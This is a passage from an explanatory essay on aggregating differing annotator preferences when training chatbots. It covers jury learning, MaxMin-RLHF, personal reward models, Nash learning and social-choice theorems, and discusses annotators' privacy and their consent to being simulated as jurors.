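*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires the developer to specify whose judgement should count. The method was built for classifying online comments as toxic or not, though it could apply wherever annotators disagree. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings and their demographic details. The developer then describes a jury, for instance six women and six men. The software draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the averages.

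In the dataset, 17,280 annotators rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for all annotators, had an average error of 0.90 points on individual ratings and 1.12 on Black annotators' ratings. The jury model's average error was 0.61 overall and 0.65 for Black annotators.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 moderators whose juries they could analyse gave non-White people a share of the seats 2.9 times their share in the dataset. The juries reached a different verdict from the standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. Some of these changes may come from the better predictions rather than the choice of jurors, since the comparison changed both at once. The study also could not show that the new verdicts were better, only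 that they were closer to what the chosen jurors would have said.

On the presenter's question, a jury of seven people who love the joke and five who hate it would vote for A over B. If the developer gives two of the first group's seats to the second, B wins. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they want companies to publish the composition of their juries. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame, which Coyne calls responsibility laundering.

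### Serving the worst-off group

A developer might prefer not to pick winners at all, and instead protect whoever does worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first sort annotators into groups by their labels. They start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on its own annotators, and repeat until the groups settle. The language model then trains on:

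$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and raises that group's reward.

Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1, their second 0.5 and their last 0, and there is no penalty for drift. If the chatbot always gives B, the 55 people get 0.5 and the 45 get 1. If it gives A a third of the time and B the rest, both groups average 0.67, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group a higher average. Group size doesn't affect this result, which would be the same if five people preferred A instead of 55.

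But the result depends on where the developer sets zero for each group's scores, because that determines which group counts as worst off, and the labels don't settle it. Adding one point to all of the first group's scores changes none of the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but it would make the second group the worse off whatever the chatbot did, and training would then always give B.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 playing annotators from two groups with different tastes. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original:

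| Training | Win rate with group 1 | Win rate with group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, equal groups | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward, group 1 ten times larger | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin | 58% | 60% |

The small group gained 15 points and the large group lost nothing, but with only 50 test prompts, that gain amounts to seven or eight answers. Real people also don't divide neatly into two groups. Protecting the worst-off group is a poor rule when that group is wrong, for instance about warfarin.

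### A reward for each person

Someone who hates the joke doesn't need other people to do without it. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each user a separate reward without training a separate model for each. They learn a small number $K$ of shared reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_K$ from many people's labels, and represent person $i$ by a short list of weights:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y)$$

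Suppose one shared function scores warmth and the other brevity. A warm reply gets 1.0 for warmth and 0.2 for brevity, and a blunt one gets 0.1 and 1.0. For a user with weights of 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for brevity, the warm reply wins by 0.84 to 0.28. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the blunt reply wins by 0.73 to 0.44. When a new user arrives, the shared functions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, so a few comparisons are enough. Real shared functions aren't labeled "warmth" or "brevity", and it can be hard to tell what they measure.

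With accurate weights, the 55 people would get A and the 45 would get B. This seems clearly better than a compromise for tone. The developer still has to decide which matters are up to the user, because a patient's taste shouldn't change the advice about ibuprofen. Personalisation would also give more flattery to someone who enjoys it. Halpern and colleagues note that personalising chatbots could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and that some researchers therefore want to limit personalisation.

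Personal reward models can also be used to make collective decisions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model proposes several replies, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people, fits their weights, and adds the resulting models to the pool of jurors, without having to retrain the language model.

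### Dropping the reward

Nash learning, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced, trains on the comparisons without turning them into scores for each reply. It needs a model that predicts, for any two replies, what share of people would prefer the first. Training then looks for the language model whose answers do best against the strongest possible rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

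$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. One algorithm repeatedly compares the model's answers with answers from a blend of its current and starting versions.

With no penalty for drift, the solution for the 100 people is to give A every time. A rival that always gave B or always gave C would win 45% of comparisons against it, and one that gave B or C only some of the time would also lose. Where a majority prefers one reply to every other, Nash learning gives that reply to everyone, including the 45 people here who like it least. It mixes replies only when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example with three equal groups, where it gives each reply a third of the time.

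Nash learning therefore keeps the pattern of majorities but not the minority's wishes. Its worst-case distortion is still close to the minimum, and Halpern and colleagues report that this remains true when the developer limits drift. Even with this guarantee, the outcome can be bad. In the Pell Grant example, Nash learning would always give the reply that omits the grant, although the other reply provides more than twice the benefit.

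### Why somebody has to choose the rule

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews why classical voting theory offers no single fair rule that these methods could adopt. The best-known obstacle is Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it must always copy the ranking of one particular person.

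Borda fails the last of these demands, since removing the blunt reply changes the winner from B to A. Pairwise majority voting meets it, but its results can form a cycle, which gives no ranking. A related result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, shows that under any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible ones, somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, unless one person always decides.

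Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to personal rewards when each user gets a separate answer, because nobody needs a collective ranking. This approach doesn't work for decisions that affect other people, such as whether a chatbot may write targeted political messages.

The choice of voting rule seems to matter most when the voters differ most. Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with different weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 voted on replies to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules picked the same reply in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On marriage, Borda most often picked one reply and counting first choices picked another.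 Freedman made up the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it would arise among real annotators.

Freedman mainly used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices, because the method's result doesn't change when a near-copy of a reply is added. That is a sensible reason, but someone who cares more about compromise could reasonably prefer Borda. For the 100 people, instant-runoff voting picks the joke and Borda picks the warm reply.

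### What developers need to know about annotators

Some of these methods need much more information about annotators than others:

| Method | What the developer must record |
|---|---|
| Distributional rewards | Nothing beyond ordinary rows of labels |
| Nash learning | Nothing beyond ordinary rows of labels |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which labels came from the same person |
| Personal rewards | Which labels came from the same person, and that person's weights |
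| Jury learning | Which labels came from the same person, and any trait used to pick jurors |

The last three methods make it harder to say that a label is only information about two replies. Jury learning uses a nurse's ratings to model how she in particular judges. Gordon and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.81 points when they gave it only annotators' demographic details, and 0.61 when they also let it distinguish between individuals. We can infer that the ratings contained a good deal of information about each person that age, race and politics did not, though Gordon and colleagues don't discuss what this means for consent. If that inference is right, then on the paid-work view the nurse must have sold information about herself, and she can hardly have done that knowingly if the contract mentions only comparing replies.

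Gordon and colleagues point out that a trait such as sexual orientation may be important for assembling a varied jury but is also highly private. They add that attackers can sometimes match anonymous records to real people, and that developers should warn annotators of this risk. They call the right balance between privacy and a varied jury an open question.

The people these methods are meant to represent are often the easiest to identify. Only 54 annotators in the jury-learning test data were conservative Hispanic men. Filtering also by age, education and whether they have children may leave only one person. A standard remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. The noise hardly matters in a group of thousands, but in a group of 54 it could hide the differences the developer wanted to keep.

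Leaving out demographic questions only partly protects annotators' privacy. MaxMin-RLHF groups people using only their labels, and the groups could correspond to religion or politics. In Freedman's example, an annotator's weights show how much they value authority, loyalty and purity, which comes close to a political profile. Freedman cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights, and someone making ten comparisons probably doesn't expect to reveal that much.

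This strengthens the case for asking annotators before using their labels in this way. Keeping people's labels separate also makes it easier to respect a refusal. If the nurse withdraws from a jury, the developer can remove her vote by deleting her weights. The shared reward functions would still reflect her old labels until someone retrained them, but much less than a single pooled reward would.

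### Votes that nobody cast

Suppose the nurse worked for Northfield last year and has since left. A patient asks Northfield's chatbot whether to stop chemotherapy. The software predicts which of two replies the nurse would prefer, though she has never seen the question, and counts the prediction as one of twelve votes. Did she consent to this when she agreed to let Northfield train a chatbot on her choices?

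A simulated juror models one person, and its output counts because it is supposed to be that person's view. By O'Neill's reasoning, the nurse's consent to training doesn't automatically cover this use. Dougherty's view supports the same conclusion, since few annotators would take "we will use your choices to train a chatbot" to mean that a model of their judgement would be used to cast votes after they left. A defender of Northfield can reply that every reward model predicts how people would judge new replies, so anyone who agrees to train one agrees to such predictions. That is a fair point about a pooled reward, which doesn't predict any particular person's judgement, but it doesn't automatically extend to a model of one annotator.

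*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar conclusion about software that models a particular person's mind, such as a simulation of a patient that a clinic uses to test treatments before trying them on him. It argues that consent to data processing is not consent to being modelled, simulated or represented by a proxy, and proposes separate permissions for each in high-risk systems. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), which concerns simulated outcomes of treatments and policies, adds that people should be able to object to being simulated at all.

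Neither paper is about annotators, and a model that predicts ratings of chatbot replies is far less intrusive than one that predicts how a depressed patient will react to his family. Northfield isn't using the simulation to make decisions about the nurse. Two of Bonagiri and colleagues' worries still apply to her. Other people may treat a proxy's output as her own endorsement, and an institution may use simulated people to avoid consulting real ones.

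The predictions may also be wrong about the person they represent. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real survey respondents with language-model "twins" built to answer as they would. In one study, both rated how seriously various forms of online tracking and advertising violated privacy. The twins put the scenarios in nearly the same order as the people did, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two average rankings. But within each scenario, a twin's answer had almost no relation to that of the person it represented, and the twins rated the violations as less serious overall. Jury learning works differently and predicts individuals better, but its error of 0.61 points is still large when one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". Averaging over a jury cancels many of these errors, so a simulated jury can be decent evidence of what a group thinks even when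 its prediction for any given member is wrong.

That is a good reason to treat the output as evidence and not as votes. Twelve predictions take little compute, and a company that must answer a million questions a day can't put each one to a panel. The predictions may well represent patients or nurses better than a single reward does. But a simulated juror can't hear an argument, change its mind or refuse to answer, as a real one can. A simulated jury therefore can't give Northfield the authority that a real panel might, particularly as Northfield picks the jurors. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), which proposes a way to predict people's answers with less compute, also states that even accurate simulations must not replace human participants.

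People can authorise others to vote for them, as shareholders do when they appoint a proxy, so the nurse can agree to a simulated vote. She would need to know what she was agreeing to, and her permission should expire. Freedman suggests dropping jurors after a fixed period because a population's values drift. An individual's values drift too. A nurse who has since watched a patient bleed after taking ibuprofen with warfarin may no longer judge replies the way the model of her does. Northfield's notice could say: "We will also use your choices to predict how you would judge other replies, and will count those predictions when choosing the chatbot's answers for the next two years. You can refuse this and still do the work."
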